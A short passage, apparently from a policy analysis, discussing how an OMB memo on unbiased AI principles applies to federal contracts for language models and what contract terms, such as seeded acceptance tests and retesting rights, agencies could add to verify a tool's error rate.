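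OMB's later memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), applies to language models whether or not their use is high-impact. It requires agencies to put its principles into every new contract for a language model, and to add them to existing contracts where practicable. GovExec (2025) describes the memo as part of a campaign against "woke" AI, but one of its principles requires models to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. An agency could cite this principle when it asks a vendor to make its tool withhold "satisfied" if the evidence has gaps. To get a tool with a known error rate, the agency would have to add its own contract terms, such as a secret seeded test before acceptance, notice of every change, and the right to retest.
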